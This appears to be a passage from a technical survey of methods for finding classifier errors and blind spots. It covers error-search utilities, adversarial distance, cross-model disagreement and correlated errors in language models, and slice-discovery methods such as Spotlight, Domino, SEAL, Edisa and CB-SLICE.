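The least-confident search does well in all of these comparisons partly because coverage utility gives little weight to the confidence of the errors. The term *c*ₓ refers to the texts around an error, and the error's own confidence is only a small part of the sum. Above a threshold of 0.65, *c*ₓ also varies by a factor of only about 1.5, while the estimated chance of an error varies far more. If the program initially estimates that chance as 1 − *c*, it rates a text at 0.66 as almost seven times as likely to be an error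 as one at 0.95, so the second text needs nearly seven times the expected coverage to be chosen first. On their conference poster, Maurer and Bennette complain that such searches favour "safe bets" just above the threshold.

### A reward for surprising errors

Maurer and Bennette's alternative comes from the facility-location problem, in which a company decides where to build warehouses so that they earn as much as possible and no customer is too far from the nearest one. A discovered error corresponds to a warehouse, and the texts in the pool are the customers. The facility-location utility is

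*W* = Σ log(1 / (1 − *c*ₛ)) − (1/*n*) Σ min *d*(*x*, *s*).

The first sum adds a reward for each discovered error *s*, based on its confidence *c*ₛ. The second part is a penalty equal to the average distance from each of the *n* texts in the pool to its nearest discovered error. This penalty encourages the search to spread out, especially early on, when few errors have been found and most texts are far from any of them.

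The reward is based on how many queries a searcher should expect to need to find an error. At a confidence of 0.95, a calibrated classifier is wrong once in 20 predictions, so finding an error takes 20 queries on average. At confidence *c*, it takes 1 / (1 − *c*). Maurer and Bennette take the logarithm of this number so that the search does not use its limited queries looking for extremely rare errors. The table uses natural logarithms and leaves out the distance penalty.

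| Confidence | Average queries per error if calibrated | Reward for an error | Average reward per query if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

The last column shows that, as a side effect, the logarithm makes a calibrated classifier yield the highest average reward near the threshold, so the formula retains some of the preference for safe bets that its designers criticise. Without the logarithm, a calibrated classifier would yield the same average reward at every level of confidence, and only overconfidence could make one level more attractive than another. By these figures, a text at 0.95 is a better choice than one at 0.65 only if the search estimates that the 0.95 text has at least about a 12% chance of being an error, more than twice what its score indicates.

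The estimate therefore matters a great deal. The bandit and the coverage search both count the errors found in each cluster. Maurer and Bennette instead fit a logistic regression to all the texts labelled so far. It uses a text's features and the classifier's confidence, *c*, to predict whether the classifier is wrong, and the program refits it after every answer from the oracle. Until the oracle has confirmed at least one error and one correct prediction, the program uses 1 − *c* as the estimate.

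A regression can apply what it learns from one part of the pool to another. If "light" has appeared in several errors, the estimate rises for every review whose features reflect the word, whatever its cluster. However, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) found in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* that this search typically took some time to find its first error. On a dataset of speech sounds, it then picked up a pattern and eventually found about twice as many errors as the scores predicted. The distance penalty may contribute to the delay, since the reward alone would start the search where errors are common.

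### How the ratio ranks the searches

Maurer and Bennette used the standardized discovery ratio to compare their own search with the coverage search, the bandit and the least-confident search. The results depended on where each classifier was overconfident.

| Dataset | Confidence range with the most overconfidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, subjectivity sentences | 0.65–0.80 | All four searches alike |
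| Amazon reviews | 0.85–1.00 | Facility-location search typically best |
| Cat and dog pictures | 0.75–0.95 | Facility-location search typically best |

On the pictures, the median ratio of the facility-location search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two. Learning where a classifier is overconfident seems to help when the overconfidence lies well above the threshold. When it lies just above the threshold, a search that doesn't learn this still looks in the right place. A customer with no labels can't tell beforehand which case applies, so it is reasonable to prefer a search that handles both.

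The least-confident search also matched or beat the facility-location search on facility-location utility for the film reviews and the subjectivity sentences. Maurer and Bennette regard this as the correct outcome, because the overconfidence was near the threshold. If so, the coverage search's losses to the least-confident search on those two datasets are not evidence against it either. The conference version is more careful and says that judging either search by the other's utility would be unfair.

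The ratio is most useful when there is little to find. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues trained a new classifier on the subjectivity sentences and looked for sentences that it wrongly called subjective, a class in which it was hardly overconfident. The bandit, the coverage search and the facility-location search all found fewer errors than its confidence scores predicted, but a simple count would still have included the errors they found as unknown unknowns.

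### Whether searches get stuck

Bansal and Weld argue for rewarding coverage because a search might otherwise keep returning to one region with many errors. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti tested this on pictures of cats and dogs, faces and footwear. They measured spread as the average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest queried image. After 50 queries, the bandit, the coverage search, the least-confident search and random sampling all had similar spread. They concluded that the searches were probably not getting stuck, and the 2021 paper adds that a reward for diversity may not matter in practice.

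The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The measure covers all the queried images, including those the classifier got right. So a search could query images from all over the pool and still find nearly all of its errors in one place, as the bandit does when it samples many groups and only one contains errors. The researchers also measured distance on a compressed version of the raw pixels, in which two photographs of tabbies near a cage can be far apart if one is darker. With so few queries in a space of many dimensions, most images are far from the nearest query whatever the search does.

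The result is still a fair reason not to rely on the tabby pictures, which come from a single dataset. The bandit also spends much of a small budget exploring, so it may never have had the chance to get stuck. Nobody has repeated the comparison on text using embeddings that group reviews by meaning, where spread would better reflect the variety of errors.

### What an expected error costs

An error that the scores predict can still do harm. If a calibrated hate-speech filter passes 10,000 pages at a confidence of 0.97, about 300 of them are hateful. A search that labels 1,000 of these pages and finds 30 hateful ones has found as many as the scores predict. Its ratio of found to predicted errors is 1, so by Maurer and Bennette's standard it has discovered nothing, but an advertiser whose brand appears on one of those pages would still want it found. A search meant to remove hateful pages should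 therefore be judged by how many it finds, while the ratio is a better guide for learning where the scores are misleading.

The ratio also ignores how many blind spots a search has found. Forty confident errors on tabbies near a cage would produce an excellent ratio, and so would ten errors from each of four unrelated groups. Maurer and Bennette include a distance penalty in their utility but not in the ratio they use to compare the searches, so Bansal and Weld's first complaint applies to the ratio as much as to a simple count. Bansal and Weld hold that a good utility depends on what somebody intends to do with the errors, and they designed coverage for a customer who wants to understand the limits of a rented classifier.

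None of these rewards measures how much damage a particular error would do. Choosing a critical class does so only crudely, by treating one direction of error as serious and ignoring the other. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, went further in tests of an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They scored each of 70 tasks by the harm a failure would cause, from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action, and estimated the chance of failure separately. They replayed 824 recorded trials under different rules for choosing the next task. With 50 trials, the highest possible total was 250 points. Running every task equally often earned 62, choosing tasks by failure rate alone earned 166, and choosing them by failure rate multiplied by harm score earned 205. A version that also predicted failures from the features of each task earned 215.

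The harm score still rewards duplicates, because a task that fails every time earns the same points on every run. A similar scheme for a hate-speech filter might give more points for a missed threat than for a missed insult, but it would also need to give fewer points for the tenth missed threat of the same kind.

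## Warning signs that need no labels

The searches described so far rely on the oracle's answers to locate errors, so they have little to guide their first queries. Ranking unlabelled texts by their estimated chance of being misclassified would give these searches a better start, though it could not prove any prediction wrong, because the same texts and confidence scores are compatible with different true labels. Researchers have tested two signals for such a ranking: how easily a small change to the input flips the prediction, and whether another model predicts a different label.

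### How easily a prediction flips

In 2020, Bennette and colleagues proposed a measure for images called adversarial distance, based on two earlier findings. The first was that some images need much less alteration than others before a classifier changes its answer. Researchers had used such images to discover that a classifier confidently mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights. The second was that predictions are easiest to change when they depend on "non-robust" features, which predict the label in the data but have little to do with the task as people understand it. A confident prediction that is easy to change may therefore depend on a feature like the blue sky.

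Predictions with high confidence usually take more alteration to flip, so the raw amount would mostly repeat what the confidence score already says. Adversarial distance is the difference between the change a case needs and the change that is usual at its confidence:

*D*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) − *F*(*c*),

where *m*(*x*) is the average change per feature that flips the prediction for *x*, and *F*(*c*) is the usual change at confidence *c*.

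In 2021, Bennette and colleagues extended the method from images to any classifier with numerical features. It has five steps.

1. The program builds an imitation of the classifier, because the searcher usually can't see inside the original. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs that cover the range of every feature, asks the classifier for its confidence in the critical class on each, and trains a small neural network to reproduce the answers.
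2. For each case in the pool, the program uses the imitation to work out which way to move each feature to undermine the prediction. It moves them all by a small step and repeats this until the real classifier changes its answer.
3. It plots the change each case needed against the classifier's confidence and fits a smooth curve through the points.
4. It measures how far each case lies above or below the curve.
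5. The oracle labels the cases furthest below the curve.

Three invented book reviews show why the curve matters.

| Review | Confidence | Change needed | Usual change | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Review C needs the smallest change, but that is normal for a prediction at 0.70. The oracle would label A first.

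Only the last step uses true labels. But the method needs many predictions, and the researchers assumed that the searcher could request as many as necessary, which may be expensive for a customer who pays per text. The curve also comes from the same pool as the cases. If most of the predictions at 0.92 confidence belong to one blind spot, flipping easily becomes normal at that confidence, and none of them stands out.

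The evidence from images is fairly good. In the 2020 experiments on cat and dog pictures, adversarial distance found four times as many errors in 20 queries as the confidence scores predicted, and more than twice as many in 50. These figures are averages over 1,000 random samples of the pictures. The bandit, the coverage search, the least-confident search and random sampling all found about as many errors as predicted. Adversarial distance chose images with about the same confidence as random sampling did, so it did not find the extra errors by picking doubtful predictions.

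Most of the first errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which fits the removal of black cats from the training data. Bennette and colleagues suggest that such pictures contain evidence for both "cat" and "dog". In one, a person's light-coloured hand counted most towards "cat". After a slight alteration, the classifier answered "dog", and the dog's dark nose counted most.

### The 2021 test

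Bennette and colleagues tested the general version on three datasets, each with a deliberately biased training set. From each dataset, they drew 100 random samples of 250 cases that the classifier had assigned to the critical class with confidence above 0.65, and they allowed 50 queries per sample. They scored the searches by the standardized discovery ratio, which is the number of errors found divided by the number predicted.

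| Dataset | Features | Overconfidence in the critical class | Ratio for adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity sentences | 10 | Almost none | Near 1 |
| Speech sounds | 6 | At lower confidence | Near 2 |
| Yeast proteins | 2 | At high confidence | Higher, but falling as queries continued |

Adversarial distance had the highest average ratio on all three, although it did not always find the most errors. Because the facility-location search is slow to find its first error, the researchers suggest starting with adversarial distance and passing the first errors it finds to a search that learns.

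The sentences are the only text, and the results on them are weak evidence of how the method would work on text in general. The researchers had compressed each sentence's word counts into ten numbers. The program altered those numbers, and the result may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. There was also hardly any overconfidence to find. A ratio near 1 is still slightly encouraging, because random sampling scored below 1 on the same sentences, so the ranking seems to have carried some information.

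The yeast result is hard to interpret, despite its high ratio. That classifier was linear, like the sentiment classifier that counted "light" as praise, so a step of a given size always changes the raw score by the same amount. Two cases with the same raw score therefore need the same change to flip. If the confidence depends only on that score, as it usually does, every case should lie exactly on the curve. The differences the search used would then come from flaws in the imitation, the size of the steps or the fit of the curve. A curve that ran slightly too high where the classifier was most overconfident would have led the search to the right cases by accident. The runs also overlapped heavily, since the yeast test set has only 490 cases and each sample contained 250.

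### Flipping words instead of numbers

No later study seems to have tested adversarial distance on a classifier that reads raw text. The researchers expected the imitation model to do worse as the number of features grows. For text, they suggested replacing the artificial inputs with a large collection of real ones. They had not tried the method on classifiers trained to resist attacks.

Distance is also harder to define for text. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) counts the words that have to change to flip a prediction. It allows only replacements that preserve the meaning, because replacing "best" with "worst" should flip the prediction. But a word count is a coarse measure. The classifier gets the review "a light, easy read with nothing in it" wrong and the laptop review "light and easy to set up, nothing to complain about" right, yet both predictions flip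 when neutral words replace "light" and "easy". Both reviews have a distance of two words and the same confidence, so neither measure shows which one is misclassified.

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) measures how often replacing a single word flips a text classifier's answer, but only for sentences the classifier gets right. It therefore can't show whether misclassified sentences flip more easily, which they would have to do for easy flipping to be a warning sign.

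Even a good measure of distance from the decision boundary would miss errors caused by a wrong rule that the classifier has learned thoroughly. Suppose a hate-speech filter flags any post with several slurs. It would flag a benign post that quotes six slurs to condemn them, and someone would have to replace most of the six to change the prediction. The prediction is wrong, but it would rank among the least suspicious in the pool because it is confident and hard to flip.

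### Disagreement between two models

A second model trained differently may not have learned the same rule. Suppose two filters sort the same texts into hateful and benign, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both are wrong on a share *b* of the texts. With only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

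*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

If two filters each err on 10% of texts and both err on 8%, they disagree on 4%. In a pool of 10,000 texts, a person who labels the 400 disputed ones finds 200 errors by the first filter, or one for every two labels, compared with one for every ten under random sampling. But the first filter's other 800 errors are among the texts on which the filters agree, so labelling the disputed texts finds only a fifth of its errors. If the filters' errors were independent, both would err on 1% of texts, and labelling the disputed texts would find nine-tenths of each filter's errors.

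Drawing on practical experience, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. Its test bed, which runs many language models on the same application, had accepted a wrong translation without any warning. The error was found only because a second model, brought in to save money, produced a different output.

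With three or more classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore separates how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are. For the two filters, the first rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and the second is always 100%.

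A classifier's predicted probabilities can give an earlier warning of errors than its predicted labels. *SEPP* (2021) uses gaps between several text classifiers' probabilities to detect misclassified texts. In its example, an attacker replaces two words of a negative film review with synonyms, and the attacked classifier's probability for "negative" falls below 0.5. The probability from BERT-large, a language model the attacker did not target, falls only from 0.79 to 0.78. A large gap is expected here because the attacker designed the text to fool one particular model. Gaps may be smaller when a blind spot arises naturally from training data both models share.

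Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested the idea on ordinary errors. They gave a second language model the first one's answer and measured the improbability the second model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). For a one-token answer, such as a class label, their measure is 1 divided by the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label.

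One study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured by AUROC how well each signal separated wrong answers from right ones. The second model's surprise at the first model's answer averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For OLMo-7B, the model's own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Qwen-7B's surprise scored 0.90. Asking the second model whether the answer was right did little better than chance.

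The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so the results do not cover a weaker model checking a stronger one. The signal also failed where the models lacked the same knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions, AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. The two models' accuracy differed by one percentage point.

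### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If errors are independent, agreement rates can also reveal how accurate the models are. Take two filters with the same error rate *e*. They disagree when exactly one errs, so *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), and anyone who measures *d* can solve for *e*. Three filters allow separate estimates. If each errs equally often on both classes and does better than chance, then

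1 − 2*d*₁₂ = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂),

and likewise for the other two pairs. This gives three equations for three unknown error rates.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a more general method. It estimates the true labels from the votes, calculates each voter's error rates against those estimates, uses the error rates to improve the estimates, and repeats. Several later methods also use agreement on unlabelled data, including one by Jaffe and colleagues (2016) that allows for some dependence between classifiers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out that most of these methods assume that errors are independent once the true label is known, so they fail when models share errors.

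The two filters that share errors on 8% of texts disagree on 4%. Solving 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.04, which assumes independent errors, gives an error rate of about 2%, but the true rate is 10%. The estimate is too low because the calculation counts nearly all the shared errors as correct answers. A third filter with the same overlap would not help, because the three equations also give 2%.

### How often language models share errors

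How useful both signals are therefore depends on how much real models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
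| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random baseline understates how often independent errors would coincide, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The figures also don't measure how often both models err. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a more accurate second model as a checker can therefore mean choosing one that shares more of the first model's mistakes.

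Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied text classification directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, nine votes with average correlation *φ* carry as much information as

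9 / (1 + 8*φ*)

independent votes, which comes to 2.2. No number of further models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). On the other 22 pairs that all nine got wrong, their answers differed, so a searcher would at least have seen disagreement.

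The nine models disagreed on 681 pairs, including about 250 of the 280 that the majority vote got wrong. However, only 37% of the disputed pairs were errors, compared with 28% in the whole set. Adding models reveals more errors, but it also adds so many disputed texts that labelling them becomes little better than labelling a random sample. The method of Dawid and Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than a simple majority vote at 72.0%.

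Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and some "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole overlap, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Mixing models from different companies didn't help much. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

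Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 problems may have had a faulty reference answer, which would make every model look wrong. The small number of problems also leaves a wide margin of error.

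The overlap in errors varies a good deal by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The two filters that share errors on 8% of texts have a correlation of 0.78, which is closer to the three models' average than to the 0.39 average for Kohli's sentence classifiers. If two filters each erred on 10% of texts with a correlation of 0.39, both would err on 4.5% of texts, and they would disagree on 55% of each one's errors.

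### Errors hidden by agreement

Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of errors exposed by disagreement between two classifiers, using 15 open models and five datasets of true and false claims, including claims about film reviews. They compared the models' own yes-or-no answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Disagreement between two probes exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims. On the film reviews, disagreement between two models' own answers typically exposed only 1%, largely because the models answered yes too often. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors but barely changed how often both probes labelled the same false claim true.

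Asking each model about a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "this review is positive" and "this review is negative", they must share an error, whichever claim is true. After correcting for the tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8–37% of the claims two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets. Contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2–11% were false.

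An ordinary text classifier can't give contradictory answers in this way, because its class probabilities add up to 1. The check also misses any pair of models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Swapping the true labels of the two claims would make both models correct without changing their answers, so no calculation on those answers could distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer.

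Texts on which the models agree can still be ranked by how certain the models are. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its decision boundary. Among the 10% of claims closest to the boundary, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A detector trained on labelled shared errors did better than this ranking with one type of probe and worse with the other, and it lost much of its accuracy on datasets it had not seen. Ranking by certainty still puts false claims that both probes accept with high confidence at the bottom of the list.

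## Grouping errors by the model's internal representation

Looking for disagreement between models misses errors that the models share and make with high confidence. A labelled validation set exposes those errors, but someone still has to group them. Slice discovery automates the grouping. It takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset whose error types are not marked, and returns groups of similar texts on which the classifier does badly.

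The labelled texts must come from outside the training data. A deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* points out, so its few mistakes there are a poor guide to its mistakes on new texts.

### Texts as points

A neural classifier converts a text into a list of numbers at each layer and computes the class scores from the list produced by the final hidden layer. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that list has 768 numbers. The final list can serve as the text's embedding, and texts that the network has learned to treat alike generally have embeddings near one another.

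Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. Two complaints about late parcels might be at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a review of a novel might be at (0.1, 0.9). Adding up the squared differences gives a squared distance of 0.02 between the two complaints and 1.28 between the first complaint and the review.

The classifier computes its scores from the final layer, so it gives nearly the same scores to texts whose representations there are close together. Checking whether it misclassifies many of these texts requires true labels.

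### Moving a spotlight through the final layer

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the final layer for the region where the classifier's average loss is highest. The loss on a text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. With two classes, a wrong answer costs 3.5 at a confidence of 0.97 but only 0.8 at 0.55.

The spotlight has a centre *μ*, and every text gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

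*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *b*‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖², 0),

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of text *i* and *b* sets how narrow the spotlight is. With the centre on the first parcel complaint and *b* = 2, the second complaint has a weight of 0.96 and the novel has a weight of 0. The program chooses *μ* and *b* to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ *k*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ, subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*,

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on text *i* and *S* is the minimum size. Without the minimum, the spotlight could shrink onto the single text with the highest loss.

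This objective gives more weight to confident errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of one region at a confidence of 0.95, and on 45% of another region at 0.55. The average loss is about 0.93 in the first and 0.69 in the second, so the spotlight moves to the first even though its error rate is lower.

The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find a second region, the program reduces each text's loss in proportion to that text's weight in the first spotlight, then searches again. Each search took less than a minute.

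The user has to choose *S*, because no formula can measure whether a group is meaningful to a person. In tests on photographs of faces, spotlights covering 0.1% of the data were hard to describe, while those covering 10% included too many images that the classifier got right. The researchers chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

### Spanish reviews and wrong labels

d'Eon and colleagues tried the method on a popular DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using 20,000 Amazon reviews. A minimum size of 5% meant that each spotlight had a total weight of at least 1,000 reviews. They could not easily see patterns by reading the reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each spotlight.

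The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier, trained only on English, tended to call negative. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels. The third contained reviews that mentioned customer service, such as returns. The classifier confidently called these reviews negative even when the customer was pleased.

Comparing predictions with labels can miss part of a blind spot, as the Spanish reviews show. A classifier that calls every Spanish review negative is right about the negative ones by accident. If 60% of the reviews were positive, its error rate would be 60%, even though the blind spot covers all of them. The word lists identify a theme but do not measure how much of the group shares it.

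Sorting the reviews by loss would not have worked, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled. One, for example, calls a CD a waste of money but has a rating of four or five stars. Labelling errors are scattered over many kinds of review, so a spotlight that has to cover 1,000 reviews mostly averages them out.

GEORGE, an older method that divides each class into clusters, also put many of the Spanish reviews together, so the finding is less likely to depend on the details of the spotlight. The results on a question-answering dataset were less clear. The spotlights tended to include questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest losses, but had little else in common. The question-answering model has a separate vector for every token, and the researchers kept only the first, which may have lost much of the meaning.

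### Clustering everything, or only the errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the whole validation set into groups at once. It fits a mixture model, which treats each item as coming from one of several hidden groups and estimates what each group looks like. The model is "error-aware" because each group has a typical embedding, true class and predicted class. Missed abuse and false alarms therefore tend to fall into different groups, even if they use similar words. A weight sets how much the classes count relative to the embedding.

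Domino uses embeddings from a separate model, which places images and captions in one space, instead of the classifier's own. On natural images, the classifier's own embeddings scored nearly 15 percentage points lower on precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the slice it should match. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, presumably because its own embeddings then contain that cue. Domino recovered 36% of the slices in 1,235 test cases, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The tests covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but no text.

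*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* makes coherence part of the objective. Its method links each item to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set with both high loss and many internal links. The set can have any shape as long as its members are close to one another, whereas a spotlight has to be round.

A third approach discards the correct predictions before clustering. In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) took roughly the 2% of texts with the highest loss, clustered them by their final-layer embeddings and had GPT-3 name each cluster. Large clusters got vague names such as "customer reviews of products", so the program split them until each had fewer than 25 texts. The researchers then measured the classifier's accuracy on every text that fitted the name, including those it classified correctly.

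| Dataset | Group | Reviews | Accuracy in group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Clubs | 574 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Yelp | Waterfront businesses | 11 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Amazon | Bath products | 78 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | The novel *Eragon* | 28 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | Mystery films | 72 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The last step matters a great deal because every cluster consists of texts with very high loss. Accuracy inside a cluster is therefore close to zero, even though the classifier gets 90% of all club reviews right. Some clusters with names such as "trashy movies" contained mislabelled reviews, which the classifier had judged correctly.

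### Finding errors in unlabelled text

Once a program has found the groups in labelled data, it can look for new members in unlabelled data. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) does this with a mixture model called Edisa. The model describes each group by its typical embedding, class probabilities and "error distance", the gap between those probabilities and the true label. A group is an error group if the classifier's accuracy on it is below a set threshold.

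The error distance of an unlabelled text is unknown, so the program adds up the possibilities for every label the text could have. It then assigns the text to the most likely group and flags it if that is an error group. In one such group, a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical had accepted several sentences with a misplaced preposition, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on."

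Hua and colleagues tested Edisa with three language models on nine text datasets, including three on toxic comments. The table gives the average percentage of flagged texts that the classifier got wrong. They compared Edisa with picking the same number of texts by low confidence or at random.

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino's mixture model | Lowest confidence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
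| BERT | 63 | 51 | 51 | 31 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | 47 | 50 | 32 |
| ELECTRA | 51 | 38 | 47 | 18 |

On the grammar dataset, Edisa flagged 38 of BERT's 1,043 predictions, and 24 of them were wrong. That is only three more than the 21 errors among BERT's 38 least confident predictions. BERT probably made about 230 errors on this dataset, so Edisa found about a tenth of them.

About half of the advantage came from learning which ranges of probability go with errors, rather than from meaning. A version that used only the class probabilities beat the lowest-confidence choice by 3.8 percentage points on the grammar dataset and 3.9 on a question dataset. The full version, which added embeddings and error distances, beat it by 7.9 and 7.0 points.

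It is unclear how many of the flagged errors are unknown unknowns. Hua and colleagues count all wrong predictions, regardless of confidence, and their settings give more weight to the probabilities than to the embeddings. Many of the flagged texts may be low-confidence cases that a reviewer would have seen anyway.

Edisa needs no labels for the new texts, but it does need a labelled validation set, which Hua and colleagues recommend making at least twice as large as the unlabelled set. The number of errors in the validation set probably matters more than this ratio, since Edisa can recognise only the kinds of error that appear in that set. Hua and colleagues suspect that Edisa did worse with ELECTRA because that model made too few errors to learn from. Edisa's results also depend on its settings. When it used all 1,024 numbers of each embedding instead of a compressed version, it flagged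 only one text in the grammar dataset, and the prediction was right.

### Asking which texts belong to a slice

A person can also help decide which texts belong to a group. In the toxicity experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the true class of every text is already known, so the labelling budget covers only questions about whether a text belongs to a group.

They compared two representations of toxic comments, both based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One was the ordinary embedding from the second-to-last layer. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each nonzero number stands for one recognisable feature. For each representation, they trained a small neural network and a simpler linear classifier to recognise members of a slice. The table gives the best results for comments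 with the attribute "disagree".

| Representation | Classifier of membership | Accuracy | Membership labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Embedding | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The neural network reached the best result with the fewest labels, but it needed careful tuning. The linear classifier with sparse features needed little or no tuning, so it may be the better choice when there are few labels to tune with.

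Slices with a shared vocabulary were much easier to recognise. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy, while accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with up to 1,000. This would be expected if the program partly recognises words, and it suggests that a blind spot for sarcasm would take more labels to find than one for a particular group of people.

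The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each attribute is. If 80% of comments lack the attribute "disagree", a program that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. People had also defined the attributes used as slices beforehand, so the experiment measures only how easily a program can learn the boundary of a slice that somebody has already thought of.

### Grouping by concepts

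An embedding doesn't show why the texts grouped by it belong together. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand and then computes the class from those concepts alone. A hate-speech filter of this type might predict "contains an insult", "refers to a protected group" and "quotes somebody else".

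CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified items and finds the concepts that would most change the model's answer if altered. It clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, then lists the concepts that most affect which errors belong to each cluster. In one case, a model classified land birds as water birds because it had wrongly labelled them medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

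The method can also separate two causes of error. Sometimes the model gets a concept wrong, as with the size of the birds. Other times it gets every concept right but still chooses the wrong class, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. If a filter wrongly flagged a quoted insult, the method would show whether the filter failed to detect the quotation or detected it but didn't take it into account.

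On four image datasets with known error slices, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. Konforti and colleagues did not test it on text. The method doesn't require images, but somebody must supply the concepts and usually label them. For the bird pictures, these concepts included 112 features of birds' bodies. Somebody must therefore anticipate which concepts will matter, which slice discovery was meant to make unnecessary. If nobody included the concept "quotes somebody else", a group of quoted insults will get some other explanation.

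### Tests with planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's blind spots, so nobody can work out what share of them a method has missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built classifiers with blind spots they had chosen. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect squares. They mislabelled the training pictures that contained certain combinations, such as a square with a blue circle. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

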